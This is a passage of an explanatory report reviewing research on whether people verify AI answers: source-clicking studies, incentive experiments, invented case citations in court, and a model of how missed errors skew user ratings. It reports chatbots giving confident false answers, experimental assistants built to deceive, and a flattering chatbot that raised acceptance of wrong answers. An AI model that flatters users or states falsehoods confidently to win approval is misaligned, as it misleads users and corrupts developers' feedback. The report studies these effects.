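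People don't always click a link to check an answer, either. Some who followed a link in a summary may have wanted to read more about the subject without doubting the summary, and some who clicked on an ordinary result may have been checking the summary. The 15% figure for pages without a summary also shows that people often leave a results page without opening anything, even when no AI has answered their question.

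### When the source takes longer to search

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) varied the effort of reaching a source while keeping the task the same. Their 917 participants answered 8,253 questions about a robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The answers were in YouTube videos lasting either less than a minute or between one and five minutes. Some participants had only the videos. Others also had an AI assistant with access to the videos, and for some of them the assistant switched to plausible false answers in the last of three rounds.

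With no assistant, participants watched the relevant part of the video before answering 75% of the questions. Among those with an assistant, the most common approach, at 42%, was to ask the assistant and answer without watching that part. This approach became more common from the first round to the third and was more common with long videos.

When the assistant began giving false answers, participants did not watch the relevant part for 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. They answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly. Those who did watch it scored only 5 to 9 percentage points below people who had never had an assistant. Comparing watchers with non-watchers may exaggerate the benefit of watching, because more careful people probably chose to watch. The difference between short and long videos is more informative, since the researchers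 assigned the lengths at random. That difference fits foraging theory, but the checking rule also predicts it, because a longer video takes more effort to search.

The assistant had been reliable for two rounds, so participants had reason to expect another correct answer, and accepting the false ones was not necessarily careless. Some still became suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for about 8% of questions when the assistant was honest and 16% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 10% and 14%.

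None of this isolates the part of foraging theory that the checking rule lacks. That would take an experiment that keeps the answers, sources and stakes the same while varying how quickly participants can move on to something else worth doing. If they opened fewer sources when the next task was more rewarding, R would be influencing their decision.

### What a link tells the reader

Users have to guess what a source will yield before they open it, using cues that Pirolli and Card call information scent. On the web, these include the words of a link and the snippet beneath a search result. Bryant describes a computer model, SNIF-ACT, that scores each link by how strongly its words are associated with what the user is looking for. In recorded browsing sessions, the scores predicted well which links people followed, and the expected value of the remaining links predicted when people left a site.

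By this account, a link beneath an AI answer gives readers little reason to click. The page is clearly relevant, but readers expect it to repeat the answer they already have, since the answer supposedly came from there. The page would be most valuable if it contradicted the answer, but readers can't tell that from the website's name, and a respectable name leads them to expect that the page supports the answer.

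The best evidence on how source names affect checking comes from *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, by Knor, Reiss and colleagues, which reports a conjoint experiment with 1,417 people in Germany. The researchers showed participants AI search answers about the 2024 European elections. They randomly varied each answer's topic, its truth, the sources it cited and any disclaimer advising the reader to verify it, to measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Neither the disclaimers nor the cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People who already doubted an answer were more likely to want to check it.

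Readers may be right to trust an answer more when it cites a reliable publisher, since good sources should make errors rarer, but it is a mistake to assume that the publisher's page supports the answer. Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Aral in which links and citations increased people's trust in AI search even when they were wrong or invented. If users reward answers for having citations, as voters in public comparisons tend to, a developer can gain approval by adding links that hardly anyone opens.

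Sources had a more encouraging effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers included an explanation and whether they included clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow its correct answers and less likely to follow its incorrect ones.

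Knor and colleagues measured whether people intended to verify an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether they accepted it, so the German result is not a direct contradiction. The participants' alternatives also differed. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet, so the links were their only way to check, and they had at most eight questions. Foraging theory suggests that people would use sources more under those conditions than at home, where they can ask another question or put the phone away. Links can help people who open them and reassure those who don't, so their overall effect depends on how many people open them.

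Readers can spot some signs of error without leaving the answer. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues noted that ChatGPT could state that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo while also stating that each had hosted them twice. Participants who noticed such contradictions often asked further questions. In the larger experiment, people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, and the contradictions had arisen naturally, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. Still, foraging theory gives a reason to expect the effect, since readers can find a contradiction inside the answer without going to another source.

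Participants in the preliminary study rarely asked ChatGPT for sources until the researchers showed them examples of how to. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. In 4 other cases they checked sources and still accepted the wrong answer.

Page layout can also determine which sources people use. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot's answer to each, and a button that opened Google results for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened were links supplied by the chatbot. Participants may have preferred the button because it was prominent, because a page of results offers several sources at once, or because they wanted evidence that the chatbot had not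 selected. The checking rule does not predict which of several routes a user will notice.

### Habits that neither theory explains

Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which chatbots tend to make mistakes, and made half the answers wrong. Ordinary web pages were opened for every question by 82 participants, for no questions by 63, and for only some questions by just 54. Whether an answer was correct had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People who generally trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside pages, and people opened more ordinary pages for questions they thought would be hard for the chatbot.

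Checking everything or nothing could be rational. Pirolli and Card derive a zero-one rule, under which a forager should take all items of a given profitability or none. Every question had the same stakes, so a participant who thought the chatbot equally reliable on all six should have checked all of the answers or none. Differences between participants would then reflect how much they trusted the chatbot and how they valued their time.

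The number who always checked is harder to explain. The study paid £12.50 an hour, or about 21 pence a minute, plus 10 pence for each correct answer. Even someone who knew that half the answers were wrong, and expected checking to reveal which ones, would have gained only 5 pence on average per check, or 14 seconds' pay. Under either theory, people who valued their time at that rate should have skipped any check that took longer. Those who always checked may have been curious or conscientious, or may have taken the search button as a sign that the researchers wanted them to use it.

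For similar reasons, the study is a poor guide to how often people check at home. Most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned about the browser extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed people who habitually accept AI answers.

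Opening more ordinary web pages did not make participants measurably more accurate. Part of the reason may be that the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. Both theories allow for weak checks but assume that people know how weak those checks are. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but this finding compares different people, so it does not show that consulting a second AI made anyone more accurate.

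Neither theory includes the effect of the chatbot's manner. Half the participants had a version that used emojis and opened each answer with "Amazing question!". They checked about as often as the others but agreed with the chatbot more when it was wrong. The statistical evidence for this is modest, but if the finding holds up, friendliness can increase overreliance without reducing checking.

Skipping a check also seems to leave people surer than they should be. In the video experiment, average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether participants had no assistant, an honest one or a deceptive one, and it fell only a little when they had not watched the relevant part. Even participants without an assistant were only slightly less confident when they answered without watching, although they were 30 to 37 percentage points less accurate. Users could withhold a thumbs-up if they remembered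 that they had not checked an answer, but they have no reason to when they feel sure of it.

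## Do people check AI output more when more is at stake?

The studies of whether readers open sources did not vary how much readers stood to lose, so they could not distinguish people who weigh the stakes from people who settle for whatever looks good enough. Experiments that raise the stakes can make that distinction. In the two largest, people working with a faulty AI answered more accurately when money depended on their answers, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

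### Bigger bonuses and easier checks

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people mazes with four exits and a simulated AI that suggested which exit to take. The suggestion was wrong about one time in five. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

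The fourth of the paper's five studies varied the stakes. Its 114 participants worked on large 50-by-50 mazes and earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, the larger bonus lowered overreliance by 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), and highlighting the path lowered it by 2.47. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5, and highlighting the path cut them by a factor of about 12.

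The checking rule predicts that the bonus would make a difference. Participants' basic pay was 20 cents a minute. With one suggestion in five wrong, a check that never failed was worth an average of ten cents at the higher bonus, or half a minute's pay, and less than a second's pay at the lower bonus. Half a minute is probably enough to trace a highlighted line, but not to solve a large maze unaided.

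In the first three studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues instead varied how much effort checking took. People who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path to the exit made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, where it saved the most work. People accepted more errors when the route was written out ("left, left, up"), which was harder to follow than the highlighted path. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People therefore seem to have over-relied on the suggestions in this task because they didn't notice the errors, though a maze has no flattering wrong answer that they might prefer to the truth.

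### When effort cannot find the error

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, used a task in which extra care could do little to help. Crowdworkers read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and gave a final answer. In the first experiment, 40 people received fixed pay and 45 lost part of a bonus for each mistake. A mistake cost 80 cents of a possible $2 on half of the reviews, and ten cents of a possible $1 on the other half.

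When 80 cents was at stake, people were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch from a wrong answer to a right one after good advice, and about as good at resisting bad advice. When ten cents was at stake, they gave up correct answers after bad advice more often than those on fixed pay. They may have been saving their effort for the 80-cent reviews. If chatbot users did the same, their behaviour would distort the feedback developers receive.

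But the effects were tiny. The two significant differences measured 0.023 and 0.021 on a scale where 1 means everybody in one group outscores everybody in the other. People considered the advice for an average of 69 seconds at high stakes and 63 at low stakes, but times varied so widely that this gap could easily be chance. Haduong and Smith had rejected about three-quarters of the submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks and the use of AI, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than most.

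Accuracy was 48% at high stakes and 49% at low stakes, no better than chance. Participants could check the AI only by rereading the review, which was so unlikely to expose an error that raising the stakes could make little difference. In a second experiment, 76 people saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. Accuracy stayed at 49%, and people with ten cents at stake were again worse at rejecting bad advice than those on fixed pay.

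### Incentives with feedback

People have some ability to find errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave seven problems of this kind to 1,372 people over three experiments. Most participants could consult a chatbot beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened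 the chatbot for just over half of the problems, and when they saw a wrong answer there, they followed it about 80% of the time.

The third experiment tested whether incentives would help. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after every problem whether they were right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

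| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot answers overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right chatbot answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Problems solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Problems solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems solved with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows count only problems for which participants opened the chatbot. Participants who received the bonus and feedback rejected wrong answers more than twice as often and followed right answers slightly more often, so they became more discerning rather than more suspicious in general. They still followed 58% of the wrong answers.

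The bottom row makes this result less encouraging. The bonus and feedback raised unaided performance by 22 percentage points but performance with a wrong chatbot by only 15, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 19. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, but it gives no evidence that incentives brought people with a wrong chatbot closer to how well they would have done alone.

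The experiment also changed the bonus and the feedback together. A participant who learns that the chatbot's last answer was wrong has reason to distrust the next one, regardless of the bonus. In the checking rule, feedback corrects the participant's estimate of p, the chance of an error, while the bonus raises L, the loss. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so the rise from 20% to 42% probably overstates the effect of higher stakes alone.

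Evidence from people working without AI supports the same conclusion. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for four well-known reasoning errors, one of them with the Cognitive Reflection Test. The largest bonus was 100 times the usual laboratory payment, or more than a month's income. For that bonus, students spent 40% longer on their answers but did only very slightly better or no better. If a bonus that large hardly improves reasoning, 20 cents and a lottery ticket are unlikely to explain a 22-point gain. Feedback is a more plausible cause, although the two studies tested very different groups of people.

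Longer thought may not help someone who is thinking about a problem in the wrong way, but users can detect many chatbot errors without insight. The woman with the fever only had to read a number from a leaflet. The Nairobi findings apply best to errors that users can find only by reasoning, such as a misuse of statistics in an otherwise convincing argument.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, limited time instead of raising the stakes. Some participants had 30 seconds per problem. Evaluators in some research on training are also short of time. Accuracy with the chatbot available was 39% under the time limit and 52% without it. But those who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%), although hurried people might be expected to check less and so accept more mistakes. Perhaps most of them would have checked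 the answers so little even without the limit that it made no difference.

### Money on its own

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the financial stakes without adding feedback after each question. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could decline to answer any of them. Online text seldom mentions such details, and the language model that supplied the advice was almost always wrong. In three of the five experiments, which had 2,508 participants in total, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

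| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: no AI, no stakes | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| Correct: AI, no stakes | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| Correct: AI and stakes | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Declined: no AI, no stakes | 17% | 32% | 35% |
| Declined: AI, no stakes | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Declined: AI and stakes | 2% | 8% | 7% |

Across the three studies, the stakes restored about a third of the accuracy people lost by having the AI. Part of the improvement probably came from people consulting the AI less. In Study 2, they asked for advice on 5.4 of the six questions without stakes and 4.9 with them. In Study 3, where a reminder of the stakes preceded every question, requests fell from 5.3 to 4.5. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, so participants must have improved by overriding it.

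The participants' confidence helps explain why the money did not have a larger effect. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. In Study 2, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 without stakes and 74 with them, compared with 30 and 38 for people without AI. Someone who is 74% sure should answer, and has only a moderate reason to look further. Most of these participants were responding sensibly to a badly mistaken belief about how likely they were to be right. Raising the stakes multiplies the user's estimate of p by a larger number, but the product stays small if that estimate is close to zero.

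Participants could win at most 60 cents, although that was more than their basic fee of 30 pence. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger sums or a threat to people's reputation would have a larger effect. They also did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so the results measure how much people relied on the AI but not how often they checked it.

### Paying people to think for themselves

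Higher stakes should also make people less willing to accept an AI they know to be worse than themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the condition for a choice between accepting an answer and solving the problem unaided. If k is the effort of solving it and L is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer, a rational person accepts when

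P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − k/L.

Suppose a person earns six pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the effort of solving the problem feels like losing a penny. Then it is rational to accept the AI's answer even if the AI is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than the person. At 60 pence per right answer, the margin shrinks to less than two points.

Holstein and colleagues tried to offset k with a bonus for independent work. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with an AI's suggestion and its confidence. One group earned six pence for any correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The third also earned three pence, with a bonus of six pence for independent work on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

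People in the first group accepted the AI's suggestion 50.5% of the time, compared with 13.0% with the general bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. Accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively. Participants could also choose to solve a problem themselves and then enter the AI's answer. The rate at which they did this rose from 17% in the first group to 45% with the general bonus and 32% with the targeted one. A person who works out the right answer will often agree with the AI honestly, but some participants only pretended to work independently, and wrote that they had done so to collect the bonus.

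The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on photographs that humans usually classify better than the AI. It also slowed people down, so they completed about 24 photographs instead of 25. Both bonuses led people to reject the AI's suggestions more often on photographs that the AI classified better than humans.

These payments did not raise the stakes of being wrong, so they are weak evidence of how the feverish woman would behave. They are more useful as a warning about measurement, because an experiment that recorded only how often people accepted the AI's suggestions would have seemed to show a large drop in overreliance, even though the number of right answers barely changed.

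### When a confident AI reduces effort

The checking rule implies that people should also check less when an answer is less likely to be wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this by giving 1,501 Americans 30 statements each to classify as true or false. Each statement came with an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their own estimates.

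People spent about 40% less time on a statement, and used outside sources less, when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave it a 50% chance. This is sensible, because a calibrated AI is almost never wrong when it expresses certainty. Overall, participants said they consulted an outside source for 64% of the statements, and they clicked the Google link for 36%. Both figures are far above the 1% of visits in which Pew's participants clicked a link in an AI summary, and they show how much people will check when they are assigned and paid to do it.

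Agarwal and colleagues also found that participants relied too little on the AI when it was confident, and would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. The researchers attribute this mainly to people trusting their own information too much. Of the statements that participants had rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Outside the laboratory, a user who is overconfident in the same way might report a correct answer as an error. More checking would then bring developers more complaints, some of them mistaken.

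Consumer chatbots seldom attach a calibrated probability to each answer, so their users have less information for deciding which answers to check. In the film experiments, fluent advice that was almost always wrong raised participants' confidence. The reduced effort that Agarwal and colleagues observed is harmless only when the AI's apparent confidence matches its accuracy.

### Checking at work

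In a survey of knowledge workers that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, according to the summary in *Who Thinks First?* (2026). The workers also reported gathering less information and verifying more, and spending less time solving problems and more time fitting the AI's answers into their work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that in the same survey, confidence in one's own abilities was associated with sustained scrutiny.

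Both findings suggest that people's beliefs about themselves and the AI affect how much they check, but they do not show that confident workers check too little. Someone who uses AI for tasks it does well has reason to trust it and less to think about, which would produce the same correlation. People may also report their own effort inaccurately.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses records of conversations instead of users' memories. The company used its Claude models to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. About one in eight conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these conversations, users gave more instructions and were, for instance, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point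 out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

If documents and code serve more serious purposes than ordinary chat, this is the opposite of what the checking rule predicts. Anthropic suggests several explanations. A polished product may look finished, or it may be a design in which facts matter little. Users may also test the code or show the draft to a colleague outside the conversation. Because of this last possibility, the figures show only that people question artifacts less in the chat, not whether they check them less overall.

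Comparing weekend and weekday use comes a little closer to measuring stakes. Anthropic found that people built on or refined Claude's answers in 81.4% of conversations on the Saturday in its sample and 87.9% on the weekday with the highest rate. The company suggests that this reflects a modest difference between casual and purposeful use. People can refine an answer without verifying it, but conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as those without to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. The sample leaves out people who asked one question and left.

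### Invented cases in court

Lawyers keep citing cases that do not exist, even though they have a great deal to lose and looking up a case is easy. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that AI has invented. It includes *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 New York case in which a lawyer relied on fictitious cases from ChatGPT. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), published by a software vendor, uses the same data to count American decisions that involve a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

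UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees and recommended that the state bar find the attorney incompetent to practise. Suppose that looking up a citation takes $25 worth of a lawyer's time, and that a court notices one invented case in ten. Even if the fees were the only loss, the check would be worthwhile whenever the chance that a citation was invented exceeded one in 220. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. Not all of those errors are invented cases, but a lawyer who knew these rates could hardly justify skipping the check to save time.

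Lawyers can less plausibly claim now than in 2023 that they didn't know a chatbot could invent a case. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers who have heard the warning may still think the citations in front of them look genuine, or may have stopped checking after seeing many that were genuine. People who represent themselves also file invented citations, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in a collection of more than 1,000 such filings (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). Some of these people may not know where to look up a case.

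These counts do not measure how often lawyers check, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated citations that a lawyer verified, or how many invented ones no court has noticed. The increase since 2024 could reflect wider use of AI and more alert judges, even if each lawyer has become more careful. The cases show that high stakes do not guarantee verification, but most lawyers may still check most citations because so much is at stake.

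### How much depends on the stakes

The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the failure to check would disappear if people had more to lose. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the bonus and feedback reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed from 80% to 58%, a fall of a little over a quarter. In the film experiments, money alone restored about a third of the lost accuracy. Small laboratory incentives therefore seem to remove between a quarter and two-fifths of the problem. The studies of mazes and photographs do not give a comparable figure, and the one on hotel reviews suggests that incentives remove almost none of it.

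Misplaced trust probably explains more of the remainder than anything else. Participants in the film study stayed about 74% confident in their answers with money at stake. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues review research in which people followed AI advice against clear evidence and their own interests, and some considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

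Inability to spot errors matters most when the only way to check is to think harder. The readers of hotel reviews could not tell genuine from fake whatever the stakes, and people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about three-quarters lower odds of following Shaw and Nave's chatbot when it was wrong. The effect of habit is harder to isolate. Habit could explain why time pressure did not change how often people followed wrong answers, and why some lawyers skip a check they know they should make, but so could trust. None of the experiments followed people long enough to see a habit form.

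These results suggest that stakes distort complaints less than in the earlier hypothetical example, where developers received twelve times as many reports of high-stakes errors as of low-stakes ones. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 42% of wrong answers with the bonus and feedback and 20% without. If one rejection in ten led to a report, a thousand wrong answers in each condition would produce about 42 and 20 reports, a ratio of roughly two to one.

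The true ratio could be higher. Twenty cents is a much weaker incentive than the risk of liver damage, and even unpaid participants know that a researcher is interested in their answers, which may make them more careful than the man in the pub. The ratio could also be lower, since few chatbot users receive the feedback that helped these participants. But even with money and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw, so a developer who listened only to users with something at stake could still miss most of the errors.

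## How do unnoticed errors change which model looks better?

Developers use feedback both to find individual mistakes and to choose between versions of a model. If users miss most errors, the version that makes more of them can still get better ratings. A short formula shows when this can happen. The numbers used with it are only illustrative.

### Two chatbots and their ratings

Let u be the share of answers that users approve of, among those they have not found to be wrong. It applies equally to right answers and to wrong ones that nobody has noticed, because a user who has not spotted an error has no reason to treat the two differently. Let e be the error rate and x the catch rate. Users then find a share e·x of all answers to be wrong. If they never approve of those,

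approval = u(1 − e·x).

Suppose Model A is accurate but dry. It errs in 5% of its answers, and its u is 70%. Model B errs in 20% of its answers but is warmer and more confident, so its u is 75%. The hypothetical users described earlier had catch rates of 4% at low stakes and 48% at high stakes.

| Illustrative approval | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes (x = 4%) | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| High stakes (x = 48%) | 68.3% | 67.8% |
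| Overall, if 90% of use is low-stakes | 69.7% | 73.7% |

High-stakes users slightly prefer A, but B wins overall by four percentage points. A developer who compared the totals in an A/B test would release B, which makes four times as many errors as A.

Model A leads only if u_A(1 − e_A·x) is greater than u_B(1 − e_B·x). Collecting the terms in x gives x(u_B·e_B − u_A·e_A) > u_B − u_A, so when B is the more appealing model and the bracket is positive, the catch rate has to exceed

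x* = (u_B − u_A) / (u_B·e_B − u_A·e_A).

The numerator is B's advantage in appeal, and the denominator is the extra approvals B would lose if users caught every error. Here the threshold is 0.05 / (0.15 − 0.035), or about 43%.

The threshold can also exceed 100%, in which case B wins even if users catch every error. This happens when u_B(1 − e_B) is greater than u_A(1 − e_A). For example, if u_B were 84%, users who caught every error would approve of 67.2% of B's answers and 66.5% of A's. Unnoticed errors would widen B's lead but would not cause it.

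Because approval falls in a straight line as x rises, the overall result depends only on the average catch rate across all use. With 90% of use at low stakes, that average is 8.4%. High-stakes questions would have to make up almost 90% of use before the average reached 43%. Even that might not be enough with real users, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of wrong chatbot answers without a bonus and feedback and 42% with them. B would win at both rates, though by only 68.7% to 68.5% at the higher one.

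Overall approval can also hide very poor performance at high stakes. Suppose B gets every high-stakes question wrong and 11% of the others, so its overall error rate is still 20%. Its approval at high stakes falls to 39%, but it still wins overall, 71.1% to 69.7%. The developer would see the problem immediately in a separate approval rate for high-stakes conversations, but calculating that rate requires knowing which conversations are high-stakes.

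### How many errors a little charm can buy

When error rates are low, the formula implies that B's appeal (u) must exceed A's by a proportion of roughly x(e_B − e_A) for B to match A's approval. At a catch rate of 4%, fifteen extra errors per hundred answers therefore lower B's approval by only about 0.6%.

| Catch rate | Appeal (u) that B needs to match A |
|---|---|
| 4% | 70.4% |
| 8.4% | 70.9% |
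| 48% | 75.6% |
| 100% | 83.1% |

Suppose a friendlier opening line raises Model A's u from 70% to 71%. If users catch 8.4% of errors, the error rate could then rise from 5% to nearly 22% before approval fell below its old level, compared with only 6.3% if users caught every error. A developer who keeps whichever changes raise approval may therefore unintentionally accept many that make the model less accurate.

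If A and B are equally appealing, A wins at any catch rate above zero, but its lead is harder to detect when the catch rate is low. With u at 70% for both and a catch rate of 8.4%, A leads by 0.9 points, and a developer would need about 43,000 ratings of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual significance level. If users caught every error, about 330 ratings of each would be enough. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect 43,000 ratings, but when B is more appealing, more ratings only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

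### Complaints that are missing for a reason

Written complaints and error reports avoid part of this problem because charm doesn't offset errors in a count. If the same mix of people uses both models and catches the same share of errors in each, Model B will draw four times as many complaints as Model A. The comparison fails when the models have different users. Suppose professionals who catch 48% of errors use A, while casual users who catch 4% use B. Users then catch 2.4 errors per hundred answers from A and 0.8 per hundred from B, so the more accurate model draws three times as many complaints.

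Complaints about a single model also understate the share of its errors that occur at low stakes. Suppose a model errs equally often at low and high stakes, and 90% of its use is at low stakes. Out of 1,000 errors, 900 occur at low stakes, where users catch 36, and 100 occur at high stakes, where users catch 48. If users are equally likely to report any error they catch, only 43% of reported errors come from low-stakes use, compared with 90% of all errors.

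Statisticians describe such data as missing not at random, a term that grew out of work by Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Data are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to the people or the values, as when a server fault deletes every tenth rating. Despite the name, data are missing at random when the gaps depend only on things the analyst has recorded. If users with company accounts complained more than users with personal ones only because of the account type, a developer could correct for that by giving complaints from personal accounts more weight. Data are missing not at random when the gaps depend on something unrecorded, which may be the missing value itself.

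Both apply to chatbot errors. The man in the pub doesn't complain about the six-gram answer because he has little at stake, and the log doesn't record his stakes. Users are also less likely to complain about plausible errors than absurd ones, so the nature of the error affects whether the developer hears about it.

A chatbot developer can't tell which complaints are missing, whereas a polling firm at least knows who refused to answer. Collecting more feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because the same errors still go unreported.

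### When the bias would disappear or reverse

If users caught the same share of errors at every level of stakes, complaints would match the true mix of errors, but ratings could still favour the less accurate model. At a uniform catch rate of 8%, B would beat A by 73.8% to 69.7%. Ratings rank the models correctly if users catch most errors at every level of stakes, as they may with code that crashes, or if the more accurate model is also the more appealing one.

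People with a lot at stake may also be less willing to report the errors they catch. A lawyer might not want to send a client's conversation to the developer, and someone with a fever may have more urgent things to do. If high-stakes users reported a caught error one-twelfth as often as low-stakes users, the complaints would again match the true mix of errors. If they reported even less often, the complaints would contain too many errors from casual use.

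The formula counts each noticed error against one answer, but a person who catches a chatbot in a serious mistake may also mark down its next few answers or stop using it. In the illustrative case, A would win overall if each noticed error made a model lose approval on more than about five answers. If the number were above about twelve, inaccuracy would lower ratings more than if users caught every error and held it against only one answer. Users may well react this strongly to a wrong drug dose, but it is hard to imagine them doing so over a wrong quiz answer.

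Users sometimes reject correct answers, as Agarwal and colleagues' participants rejected true statements. This can push the bias further in the wrong direction. If they wrongly reject a share f of right answers, approval becomes

u(1 − e·x − (1 − e)f).

When f is greater than x, a model gains approval by making more errors, even if it is no more appealing than its rival. This is most likely on subjects where a false belief is common, because people who hold the belief complain when a chatbot corrects it, but hardly anyone complains when a chatbot repeats it.

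The formula also assumes that errors are equally easy to catch in both models. If B's confident manner both pleases people and hides its mistakes, high-stakes users might catch only 24% of them while still catching 48% of A's. B would then win at high stakes too, by 71.4% to 68.3%. Whether a confident or friendly manner raises ratings this much in live products depends on what people use the rating buttons for.

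### Failures that users do not mention

A great deal of feedback is missing from real conversations, although the data here don't include a measure of stakes. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those, gave a clear sign in 12%, and gave mixed signs in 9%.

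These failures include much more than factual errors. In what Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it, which is the situation the formula describes. In a "silent mismatch", the response serves a different goal from the one the user intended. The most common label, "the walkaway", covers conversations that end abruptly. Some of these may not have been failures, because satisfied users also leave without saying anything.

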